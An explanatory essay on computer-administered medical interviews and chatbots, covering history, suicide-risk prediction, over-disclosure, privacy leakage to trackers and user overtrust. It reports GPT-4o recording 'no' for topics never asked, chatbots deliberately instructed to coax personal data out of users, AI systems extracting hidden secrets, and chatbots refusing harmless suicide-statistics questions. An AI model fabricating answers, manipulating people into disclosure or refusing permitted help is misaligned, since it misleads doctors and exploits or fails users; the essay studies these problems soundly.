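The model left fewer items unclear than the clinicians did, partly because it asked about more of them, which is an advantage. But it also gave about two answers per interview on topics that had never come up, compared with fewer than one for the clinicians. If those answers counted as unclear, the shares of unclear items would be 43 percent for the model and 58 percent for the clinicians, so unsupported answers account for about half of the original gap.

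Every unsupported answer was a "no", and nearly all were correct, because "no" is usually the right guess about something most people don't have. But the guess is wrong for the few patients who do have it, and they are the ones for whom the question matters. The entry "no cannabis use" looks the same whether the patient said so or the model assumed it, so the next doctor has no reason to ask again. A rule-based summary that omits negatives leaves the doctor uncertain, whereas a model may give the doctor a false answer.

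Doctors do this too, as the notes from the Veterans Affairs clinics showed. The comparison is also small, and it is somewhat unfair to the clinicians because intake interviews at Johns Hopkins routinely take more than an hour and clinicians do not normally type them. GPT-4o filled in the scoring form from the transcripts of both groups, so some of the unsupported answers attributed to clinicians may be GPT-4o's. The clinicians' own forms agreed with GPT-4o's on 87 percent of items. A clinic that uses a model to summarize interviews should therefore allow "not asked" as an entry and check that the model uses it.

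### Why clinics seldom used the interviews

A good summary is of no use in a clinic that does not offer the interview, and computer interviews remained rare. Britain's National Health Service commissioned reviews and workshops on them in the 1990s, but few systems became part of routine care, according to *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009*. *Person-based design and evaluation of MIA, a digital medical interview assistant*, a later paper on an interview program for radiology, describes such systems as unused in clinical routine after four decades, which is too strong because several American record systems included Instant Medical History by 2007.

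John Greist, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin who developed computer interviews, blamed the profession more than the programs. Greist, Klein and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health*, describe clinicians who feared losing money, status or the most enjoyable part of their work. Greist and his colleagues predicted that doctors would hand over a task once it became tedious and brought little prestige. In coronary care units, for example, doctors gave the drugs themselves until the novelty wore off, then passed the job to nurses. Taking a history is different because many doctors consider it their central skill.

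The group also blamed developers, saying that universities rewarded researchers for building and evaluating programs, not for selling them. These explanations are plausible, but they come from people whose own programs clinicians had been slow to accept, and the article reports no survey of the clinicians.

The way doctors were paid could discourage or encourage them to use computer interviews. In 1983 a computer interview cost less than $5 an hour, while psychiatrists commonly charged $100. A psychiatrist paid by the hour would lose income if the computer did part of the work, although some were already charging patients a profitable fee for computerized tests. By 2008 the incentive had partly reversed, because American doctors' fees depended on how much of the visit they documented. Physicians Practice's *Self-Service Medicine?* (2008) describes a primary care practice that found patient-entered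 histories helpful for billing, but the practice supplied no figures.

Better evidence on cost is scarce. Wald and colleagues concluded in their 1995 description of the Boston interview that full use would require clear proof of its economic benefit and fundamental changes in doctors' habits. In *The Computer Will See You Now* (2021), Spinazze, Aardoom and colleagues still found few rigorous studies of costs and benefits.

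Paper records were a more practical obstacle. According to Physicians Practice, a clinic without electronic records had to add each completed questionnaire to the patient's chart, which nearly cancelled out the time saved. Bachman replies that a clinic can print the history and add it to the chart, or use it as a template for dictation. Staff would still have to do the filing, though.

Electronic records removed much of that work. The share of American office-based physicians who used them rose from 42 percent in 2008 to 86 percent in 2017, and three of the largest suppliers offered ways to send questionnaires to patients and store the answers. Spinazze and colleagues conclude that adding a computer interview now costs little. They also note that providers often cannot access each other's records, and they attribute this more to organizations than to technology. The interviews remained uncommon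 even after most clinics had suitable records, so paper charts cannot have been the main obstacle everywhere.

Doctors also worried about time. In the military trial of Problem-Knowledge Couplers, most doctors thought the program took too long. Family physicians in the study of health-risk assessments had mixed views on whether the summary lengthened visits and whether they wanted the new information it gave them. Bachman replies that the patient's 10 to 30 minutes at the computer take no staff time, and that doctors lose the benefit when they try to confirm every answer. He would usually ignore negative answers. A patient who denies having had gallbladder surgery, for instance, is very probably right.

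That works for gallbladder surgery but not for everything, as the Stuttgart patients who denied having diabetes show. Bachman also states that computer histories lead to better clinical outcomes, but cites only his own earlier review. His strongest evidence on time comes from practices that reorganized their visits around the interview. In the German cardiology practice studied by Hauber and colleagues, the program wrote the history as text that the doctor could edit and add to her report, which saved her about an hour a day. The study covered one practice and compared it with no other, but it suggests that doctors accept the summary when it replaces work instead of adding to it.

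### Predicting suicide attempts

A clinician can wait until the appointment to read about a patient's past gallbladder surgery, but may need to know about suicidal thoughts sooner. In 1973 Greist, the engineer David Gustafson and their colleagues published a computer interview for patients with suicidal thoughts. It summarized each patient's condition and predicted whether the patient would attempt suicide. They tried it with 22 patients, who preferred it to talking with a physician.

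Slack's review, *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, cites research in which patients were more likely to tell a computer than a clinician that they had attempted suicide. *The Computer as Clinician Assistant* adds that patients often want their doctor to know about such things but feel uncomfortable raising them. Clinicians can be uncomfortable too, and may avoid asking about suicide when they worry about having to manage the risk.

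The prediction relied on Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After each answer, the program would update the odds of an attempt:

new odds = old odds × (share of attempters who give this answer / share of other patients who give it)

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten patients will attempt suicide, so the odds are 1 to 9. If 60 percent of attempters and 15 percent of other patients give a certain answer, that answer raises the odds fourfold to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. A second answer that is twice as common among attempters raises the odds to 8 to 9, or 47 percent. This simple calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If both express the same hopelessness, it counts the evidence twice and exaggerates the risk. The Wisconsin group also had to estimate by judgment how common each answer was in the two groups, instead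 of counting past cases.

In a retrospective comparison, the computer predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did. A report the following year specified that the computer was better at identifying patients who made an attempt and slightly worse at identifying those who did not. A program that predicted attempts more often would also produce this pattern, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the computer could tell the two groups apart than it seems. A clinic might still prefer the computer, since missing an attempt is worse than a false alarm.

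The later tests were small. Time's *A computer may know* reports that the program had interviewed hundreds of depressed patients and that the researchers compared its predictions with therapists' in 72 cases. The magazine tentatively favored the computer and mentioned three patients the computer had identified correctly. One more or one fewer would have changed the result considerably. Gray (2013), writing on an investment firm's website, summarizes a test by Gustafson's group with 30 patients, in which the computer identified 75 percent of the attempters and clinicians identified 22 percent. No number of attempters among 30 patients could give both percentages, so the clinicians' figure is probably an average of several people's predictions.

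In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients admitted to hospital after harming themselves. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did, and the patient's personality influenced how the psychiatrist saw the illness. In *A Computer-Based System for Identifying Suicide Attempters*, Gustafson, Tianen and Greist used two models to estimate how likely a patient was to die in a suicide attempt, and the models did better than clinicians on average.

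*Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), a much larger study that did not test a computer interview, covers 4,800 consecutive admissions to a Veterans Administration hospital. Researchers rated the patients on most of the measures that earlier work had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and attempts, but every effort to identify the individual patients failed. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, so most of the people any such test flags will be false positives. Prediction was easier for the Wisconsin patients because they had already reported suicidal thoughts, which made attempts more common among them.

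Acting on a wrong prediction can also cause harm. By 1983 a Missouri psychiatric information system no longer included predictions of which patients were dangerous to others. According to Greist's group, false positives could prolong a patient's confinement, and false negatives could lead to a patient being released too early.

Greist later worked on the electronic Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a program that asks patients fixed questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts but doesn't estimate the chance of an attempt. Drug trials use it partly because the US Food and Drug Administration drafted guidance recommending that researchers monitor participants for suicidal thoughts and behavior. In *Predictive Value of Baseline Electronic Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (eC-SSRS) Assessments*, Greist, Mundt and colleagues (2014) analyzed the answers of 8,837 participants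 in 33 studies. The more severe participants' worst past suicidal thoughts were, the more likely they were to report suicidal behavior during the trial.

The researchers did not independently confirm these later reports, so the study shows only that some answers predict other answers to the same program. A company that sells the service funded the analysis, and most of the researchers had a financial interest in the scale. But they do not present the scale as a replacement for clinicians, whose role they call "essential and pivotal" because only clinicians can provide treatment.

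### Who is on duty

A program with fixed questions can recognize an urgent answer as soon as the patient presses a key. *The Computer as Clinician Assistant* describes how the program could then highlight the answer in the report or send a message to an emergency beeper. Greist recommended this for telephone interviews, which patients could take at any hour. But someone has to be on call to respond. If 1 percent of the 116,374 people in the 1997 telephone screening had triggered an alert, clinicians would have had to respond to more than 1,100 alerts.

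Developers can reduce the number of alerts by notifying staff only when a patient reports an intention to act. But in the drug trials, none of the participants with non-psychiatric illnesses reported severe suicidal thoughts with intent during follow-up, while 11 reported some kind of suicidal behavior. An alert based only on intent would have missed all 11.

The trial sites receive the answers almost immediately and have staff who expect them, but a clinic that lets patients give a history from home may not. According to Beth Israel Lahey Health's registration of the Boston home study, the summary was on the doctor's screen at the appointment, and its use was voluntary. If that is the only arrangement, a patient who mentions suicide on Friday night could wait several days before anyone reads it. The form should at least tell patients when a person will see their answers and whom to call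 before then.

Live supervision, as in the AMIE study, closes this gap, but it occupies a physician for as long as the conversation lasts, so a clinic that used it every night would save no doctor's time. The study also did not test supervision in a crisis, because no supervisor had to stop a conversation. If a stop rule ended the chat with no physician to take over, a patient in danger could be left alone.

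### How chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts

An automatic alert is harder to build into a free conversation, where people seldom answer with a plain "yes". In one of the Johns Hopkins interviews, GPT-4o asked a simulated patient about thoughts of self-harm. The patient replied that they sometimes got tired of everything but weren't going to do anything, and the model then asked about concentration.

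According to Shi and colleagues, the model did something similar in six of ten interviews, changing the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it. In another, it acknowledged the disclosure before moving on. One interview contained no question about safety, and only two included any follow-up. A clinician who got a comparable reply from the same patient spent six consecutive messages on it, asking about hopelessness and finally about access to means. Every message from the model contained a question, whereas clinicians sometimes made a remark instead, which in one case drew a fuller disclosure.

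The model therefore detected the danger more often than the clinicians did but investigated it less often. A doctor who got only the summary might read that the patient had denied any plan, without learning that nobody had asked further about it. Newer models may follow up better, and clinics can instruct them to, but the result shows that a high completeness score does not measure how well a model follows up.

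*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put questions about suicide to three general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their replies were largely consistent when the risk was very high or very low, but varied at intermediate levels of risk. Some refusals were unhelpful. Gemini did not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

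RAND's researchers asked each question separately, whereas real users may reveal their thoughts gradually. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of whole conversations. One language model plays a person with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replies, and the system evaluates the exchange against criteria that clinicians and suicide prevention experts helped write. The test has covered chatbots from four leading providers. Simulation puts no one at risk, but a simulated person may ask for help more clearly than a real one.

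Chatbots often acknowledge the risk, express sympathy and give the number of a crisis line. *AI and Suicide Prevention* finds that they are worse at continuing to support the person afterward. Some people will not call the number, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studies people with suicidal thoughts who turn to a chatbot for emotional support, and its title suggests why some of them might be reluctant to call anyone.

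Clinic staff can phone a patient who does not ask for help, if someone has read the patient's answer and has their number. When a person writes to a general-purpose chatbot at night, there may be no staff to make that call, and a crisis line can help only if the person contacts it.

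## When people reveal too much

Over-disclosure means revealing more than the conversation's purpose requires, or more than the person would reveal if they knew where the information would go. Even if no clinician reads a chatbot conversation, the company that runs the chatbot, its advertising partners or a court might, and the candor that helps a patient in a clinic can then do harm.

A man might tell an interview program that he drinks a bottle of wine a day. His doctor can use the answer to choose safer medicines and offer treatment. But he could lose his job if his employer saw it, and it could raise the price of his life insurance or help the other side in a custody dispute. If a company trains a model on the answer, the model might reproduce parts of it for strangers. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025)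 cites an experiment in which GPT-2, an early language model, reproduced names and phone numbers from its training text.

Counting admissions cannot separate useful candor from over-disclosure, because the words may be identical. Saying more than the purpose requires is not always harmful, and the harm depends mostly on where the answers go. Someone who enjoys telling a chatbot about their grandchildren, for example, may lose nothing by it.

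### What protected patients in a clinic

In the older studies, most patients answered in a clinic or hospital, for a purpose they understood, such as preparing for a doctor's visit. The fixed questions limited what they could reveal. For example, a patient in Slack's allergy interview could press only four keys, so he had no way to mention his marriage. The doctors and nurses who read the answers had a professional duty to keep them secret. Research projects also came to need approval from an ethics committee, which reviews what researchers ask and how they store the answers, although such committees were only becoming standard when Slack began.

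These protections were never complete, since answers on the army's mental health form, for example, could affect later postings.

A general-purpose chatbot lacks most of the protections of the older patient interviews. It has no single purpose, so the same person may ask it for a recipe and then for advice about a divorce. It accepts anything a person types, and nobody has reviewed its questions in advance. The company's engineers do not owe users a doctor's duty of secrecy, and the company can change how the chatbot behaves without asking an ethics committee. The company publishes a privacy policy, but the policy mainly sets out what the company may do with the data. A hospital that uses a language model to take histories can keep all the old protections except the fixed questions.

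### Chatbots told to collect personal data

Zhan and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can get people to reveal when it is set up to do so. They made 12 chatbots by giving each of three openly available language models written instructions for four styles of conversation, then randomly assigned paid volunteers to them. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of chatting with an AI, and they could talk about anything. Afterward they rated the conversation, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data. The team excluded 98 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and analyzed data from the other 502.

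A separate program counted the personal details in each conversation, in 103 categories from names to credit card numbers. Its results agreed well with a researcher's reading of 60 conversations (kappa 0.82). The team also asked participants whether they had made anything up. For some, the team could compare what they had told the chatbot with their records on the recruitment website, and it confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

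| Style | What the chatbot did | Personal details obtained | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted, with no instruction to collect anything | Almost none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | 16 |
| Benefit first | Helped with the request, then asked | About as many as the direct style | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also sympathized, reassured and told short stories about other people | Fewer than the two above, but far more than the ordinary style | 4 |

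Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal style the most effective, which is true only if the other styles are marked down for suspicion and false answers. The direct style drew out the most details, but that count includes invented ones, so its real lead was smaller. The count also treats a hobby the same as a health problem. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

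Participants considered the direct and benefit-first chatbots riskier for their privacy and said these chatbots asked for too much. People expressed discomfort in 34 percent of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19 percent of those with the benefit-first ones. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." But people trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones and found their questions just as relevant.

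The reciprocal chatbots avoided suspicion even though they asked for data about as often as the other two kinds that collected it. Their questions seem to have fitted the conversation better. A participant who wanted advice on changing jobs told a benefit-first chatbot about awkward relations with colleagues, and it asked for the person's name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the original request. When a participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met. The participant answered at length and added that their mother had been against the relationship and still was. The question suited the subject, so it did not feel like data collection, but the answer disclosed the mother's views without her having a say.

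Sympathy probably helped too. One participant compared the reciprocal chatbot to a friend on a messaging app. A few found its stories about other people inauthentic and disliked them, and one told the chatbot it did not need the information because it was "just an AI". Some of the style's success may depend more on warmth and relevant questions than on pretending to share experiences.

For comparison, the team gave 50 other people a form that invited them to enter personal details before a chat, in return for a more personal conversation. Twelve of them (24 percent) gave any. Two of the chatbots that collected data, both running on the largest model, obtained personal details from 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43. The comparison is not quite fair, because the form had a button for continuing without giving any details. The team also excluded people who hardly used their chatbot but counted everyone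 who declined the form. However, it excluded only 30 people for this reason across all 12 groups, too few to explain a gap this large.

The design required no technical skill beyond writing instructions, and the smaller models could run on an ordinary computer. The largest model obtained more details than the smaller ones. Its users noticed that it asked for a lot, sometimes several things at once, but did not consider it a greater risk to their privacy.

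These were single conversations on a university's website, and participants may have trusted the researchers. Most chatted about everyday matters, so the amounts they revealed are weak evidence of how much a sick person would reveal. The finding about manner matters more for medical interviews. Patients in Boston liked AMIE's sympathy, reassurance and relevant follow-up questions, and clinicians learn to offer the same things. Patients therefore cannot tell from an interviewer's manner whether it is collecting their answers for their benefit.

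### What a model can work out

People can also reveal things they never meant to say. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run dozens of studies of how AI influences people, with more than 80,000 participants (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026). Some of them tested whether AI can draw out something a person wants to hide. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a team member, Gausen (2025) describes games of deception with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share a secret if their partner was an AI. Gausen calls the systems "superhuman" at extracting it.

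The result suggests that people's own caution is weak protection, since these players had reason to be on guard and patients usually don't. But the players also had to judge whether their partner was an AI, so a system that passed for human could win without being especially good at questioning. A clinic's chatbot, by contrast, does not hide what it is. Gausen gave no scores in the talk, so the size of the advantage over human players is unclear. Gausen also described a further harm, that a system can use what it has learned about people to persuade them more effectively.

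In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can infer about people when nobody is trying to extract information. They took 240 profiles from a US government health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about feeling low. They instructed it to keep personal information private unless the conversation called for it. Another model replied as an ordinary chatbot without seeing the profile. A model then read only the transcript and made up to three guesses at each of 21 facts about the person, such as age, job, marital status and history of counseling.

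The model found evidence for about nine of the 21 facts in an average conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time:

share of the profile recovered = 9.03 × 0.765 / 21 = 0.33

The share was 41 percent when any of three guesses could count. People revealed only slightly more in longer conversations, and their level of distress made no difference. In the worst case, the model correctly inferred that the person was a 43-year-old woman in a medical occupation, living with her child, with anxiety and depression and counseling in the past year. Those details might be enough for a neighbor in a small town to recognize her.

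Some of the headline figures are less alarming than they sound. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, but someone who starts a chat about feeling low has chosen to reveal that much. Facts that were not the subject of the conversation are a better measure of over-disclosure. The model guessed three demographic or social facts per conversation and got 80 percent right on the first attempt. A few of these were yes-no questions, such as whether the person has children, which the model would often get right by chance.

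Real clients may reveal their age and sex more often than simulated ones do. When Wang and colleagues applied the same method to transcripts of real counseling sessions, they inferred almost the same total number of facts per conversation, but the mix was different. They inferred the person's age in 88 percent of real sessions and 47 percent of simulated ones, and sex in 86 percent compared with 25 percent. They inferred the severity of depression far more often in the simulated chats. Real clients reveal their age and sex in passing, for example by mentioning a husband or a retirement. The team had no profiles of the real clients, so it could not measure how accurate those guesses were.

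### Who else receives the conversation

Users of a public chatbot can usually see which company runs it, but not which other companies' software the website loads. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot services, including some for health, legal and educational questions. Like other commercial websites, these can load scripts that measure traffic, target advertisements or record what a visitor does on the page. The researchers instrumented the browser to match each data transfer to the user action that caused it.

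Half of the 42 services sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many also sent users' email addresses, which lets a tracker link a conversation to a person. Chat services usually write the title as a summary of the conversation, so one such as "Coping with HIV diagnosis" would disclose sensitive health information to an advertising company.

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, found similar practices on the websites and phone apps of nine prominent services. Several passed on titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that stays the same from visit to visit. Some also gave conversations a permanent web address that anyone could open, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation. Both studies measured what left the user's device, so they do not show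 that anyone at the receiving companies read it or used it against someone. A patient who types a symptom cannot check this either.

The law protects such conversations less than many users assume. Wang and colleagues cite research in which users wrongly expected the same protection as a therapist's patients. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patients' data for them. A company that runs an interview chatbot for a hospital would normally be such a contractor. HIPAA generally does not cover the same company when people type their symptoms into its public chatbot at home. The company's privacy policy, consumer protection law and state laws apply instead. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023, for example, covers health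 data that HIPAA does not.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected confidential conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists from compelled disclosure in federal courts. A chatbot holds no license, so its users have little claim to this protection. HIPAA also allows a hospital to hand over medical records when a court orders it.

European Union law distinguishes less between clinics and chatbots. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect personal data for stated purposes and to collect no more than those purposes need, which comes close to banning them from getting people to reveal too much. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a website stores or reads tracking information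 on a user's device. Oliveira and colleagues assessed the practices they found against both laws and reported them to the companies and to European data protection authorities. Whether a particular transfer breaks the law depends partly on what the user agreed to. The GDPR does not impose a professional duty of secrecy on chatbots.

### What reduces over-disclosure

The simplest remedy is to ask for less information. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, people told the ordinary chatbots almost nothing about themselves, and those chatbots differed from the others only in their instructions. People will still volunteer information, though. Zhan and colleagues describe earlier research on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had shared medical records and payslips.

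Deciding what a medical history needs is harder. Facts like the imported licorice turn up in unexpected places, which is a reason for CLEOS to ask about every organ system. A clinic can justify broad questions because a doctor will read the answers and may act on them. A chatbot asked about a cough has good reason to ask about smoking, but none to ask for the person's name. It has reason to ask about their employer only if it can explain why the job might be causing the cough.

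A language model can also work within limits on its questions. For their study of privacy controls, Li and colleagues built an interview chatbot with six fixed groups of questions. A second model checked that each follow-up stayed on the subject and asked only one thing, and could have the question rewritten. The team added the checks because an early version drifted and skipped required follow-ups. The checks were meant to improve the interviews, but a clinic could use the same method to block questions that its purpose does not justify.

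Telling people who will read their answers lets them decide what to reveal, but it probably makes them less candid, as the experiment with Ellie suggests. If a notice leads someone to withhold a fact they would not want those readers to have, it has prevented over-disclosure. In a clinic, however, the doctor may then miss a symptom, so it is better there to limit who can read the answers and truthfully tell patients about that limit. Li and colleagues note that researchers have long doubted how well consent forms work, partly because people differ in how much of them they understand.

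People also need an easy way to refuse. In Zhan's experiment, people could ignore any question, but they answered 84 and 88 percent of the requests for personal details from the two chatbots compared with the form. Three-quarters of those who saw the form used the button to continue without giving any. The two situations differed in other ways, but it is plausible that pressing a button is easier than turning down a friendly question. Some people lied instead of refusing. One participant would not give a name and told the chatbot, "you can call me Knight for now". A false name does no harm in an experiment, but a patient who invents an answer about drinking misleads the doctor, who would be better off with a blank. If a "Prefer not to answer" option like the one on the South African tablets leads to more refusals, a clinic should count that as a success.

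Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on editing after the interview, because they randomly assigned people to the three groups in the table. The AI might suggest, for example, replacing a year with a placeholder or a school district's name with "local school district".

| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Change in identifying details after editing | – | +2.6% | −41.2% |
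| Participants who removed some details | – | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Average answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

People who could edit freely mostly left the transcript alone, or fixed typing errors and added to their answers, which explains the slight increase. The AI's suggestions clearly reduced identifying details without a significant loss of quality. The final transcripts in the AI group contained less than half as many identifying details as the unedited ones, but this group had apparently mentioned fewer even before editing, so the 41 percent reduction is the fairer measure of the effect.

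Those who had revealed the most removed the smallest share of it. The quarter with the most identifying details started with about 13 each and removed 36 percent on average, while the quarter with the fewest started with between three and four and removed 62 percent. The subject was job interviews, so it is unclear how people would edit an account of an illness. A doctor already knows the patient's name, and the details a patient might want to delete, such as an abortion or a past addiction, may be the ones the doctor needs.

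Editing also comes too late to keep the original messages from some readers. Every participant who could edit gave the researchers separate permission to keep the original transcript, so editing hid details only from people who later read the edited version. OpenAI's models had already processed each message during the interview, under terms that allowed the company to store the data for up to 30 days. On a website with trackers, other companies may receive a message as soon as the user sends it.

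A warning would have to appear before that. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes research on alerting people to private information in a message before they send it. The researchers argue that casual questions can reveal travel plans, opinions and personal circumstances without the user noticing. Li and colleagues chose to wait until the end of the interview because they wanted to observe natural behavior and suspect warnings during the conversation could make people hold back. In a medical interview, a warning would have to distinguish a symptom from a home address, because flagging every mention of an illness would discourage the answers the doctor needs.

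## When people trust the interviewer too much

People trust an interviewer too much when they expect more competence, discretion or care than it can deliver. Usually they believe that it understands their answers, that it keeps them secret, or that somebody will act on them. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, someone may know that a program doesn't understand them and still assume that nobody else can read what they type.

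### ELIZA and the belief that it understands

In the year that Slack published his allergy interview, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation and turn statements into questions (Weizenbaum, 1966). If someone typed "It seems that you hate me," ELIZA scanned the sentence for words in its dictionary, which had about 50 entries at most, and picked the one with the highest rank. It then tried the patterns attached to that word, one of which matched any sentence with "you" followed later by "me". ELIZA dropped the words before "you", swapped the pronouns and fitted the rest into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it wrote something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

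In its best-known role, ELIZA imitated a Rogerian therapist, who reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum reports that it was very hard to convince some of them that ELIZA was not human.

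The most famous case is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reports that she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, people's sense of intimacy with ELIZA persisted even after he had explained how it worked.

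These stories are weaker evidence than people usually assume. The secretary may not have wanted her boss to read over her shoulder, just as she might not have wanted him to read her diary. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of their apparent belief may have been acting. The published sample conversation is doubtful evidence too. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares it with archived versions from 1965 and concludes that somebody tidied it up before publication.

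Weizenbaum's first, practical objection was that ELIZA kept the conversation going by hiding its misunderstandings, and a program that hides them cannot get the information needed to correct them. He argued that a better test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told.

Weizenbaum's later objection was moral. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted to automate therapy because patients in state hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. John McCarthy, a fellow computer scientist, saw nothing wrong with such therapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that he feared it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. This objection would apply even if patients understood what the program was,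 so better evidence about accuracy cannot settle it.

### The beliefs that it keeps secrets and that somebody will act

Seton Hill University's page on ELIZA quotes a later version of the secretary story, by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace, in which the secretary was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of every conversation. Weizenbaum's 1967 account doesn't mention this, so it may be folklore.

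Better evidence about today's users comes from *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers interviewed all 18, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants expected privacy that the law does not give them. One reason may be that they felt unjudged by the chatbot and so assumed nobody would read their messages. "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot," one said. That makes sense because no friend was watching, but feeling unjudged has no bearing on where the company stores the messages.

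Most participants had not set out to confide in a chatbot. They began with emails or schoolwork and drifted into personal matters, so they never had to decide whether to trust it. One noticed this only when a conversation upset them. Others worried about their data but carried on because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. They relied on the chatbot without trusting it much, and it would be unfair to call that a mistake if the alternative was no support at all. Since the team recruited only regular users, the study cannot show how common any of this is.

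Even in a clinic, an urgent answer may go unread until the appointment, so a patient who expects somebody to act on it can be wrong. A sympathetic reply from the computer probably strengthens that expectation, because a person who sounds concerned is usually prepared to do something.

Researchers seldom measure this belief separately. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Jiawei Zhou, Tu and colleagues asked 500 American adults how much they agreed with 11 statements about AI assistants. One was that they could count on an AI assistant to help with a crucial health problem. Participants who had seen only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes averaged 3.13 out of 5 across the 11 statements. That average is moderate, but it combines the expectation of help with opinions about honesty and competence.

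### From asking to advising

Slack's allergy program gave no advice, so patients who trusted it too much could do little with that trust except answer more questions. ELIZA gave no real advice either, and it seemed more understanding, but it discarded almost everything people typed. Slack's program seemed simpler but passed patients' answers to someone who could use them.

A language model asks questions and then gives advice. The advice matters more than the improvement in conversation, because people who trust the interviewer too much may now act on that trust by stopping a medicine or deciding not to see a doctor.

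Good questions may also make patients more likely to believe the advice that follows. Weizenbaum observed in 1967 that we feel understood when someone asks "what we believe to be relevant questions" and finally answers ours. It is sensible to judge doctors this way, because one who asks a breathless patient about a recent flight is probably thinking of a blood clot and knows what to do about it. Good questions are weaker evidence of an AI's competence. AMIE's follow-up questions impressed the supervising physicians, but the diagnosis it ranked first was often wrong.

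### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

People who can't recognize bad advice are at risk of following it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that people had put to doctors on a health website. Four physicians judged whether its answers were accurate. In one experiment, 98 laypeople guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong.

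In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI answers rated accurate by physicians | AI answers rated less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Readiness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers accepted 87 percent of the less accurate AI answers, only eight points below the rate for accurate ones. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people overtrust AI, but two features of the design weaken that conclusion. An answer counted as less accurate even if three physicians rated it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so many of these answers may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. The doctors' answers were also harder to understand. One printed in the paper, about taping fingers, is full of typing errors, which may have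 lowered its ratings.

The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is long out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, but this does not make readers better at spotting the ones that remain. *What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that people without medical training can't weigh competing diagnoses, so they have few ways to check a recommendation independently.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistant to believe. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The team instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

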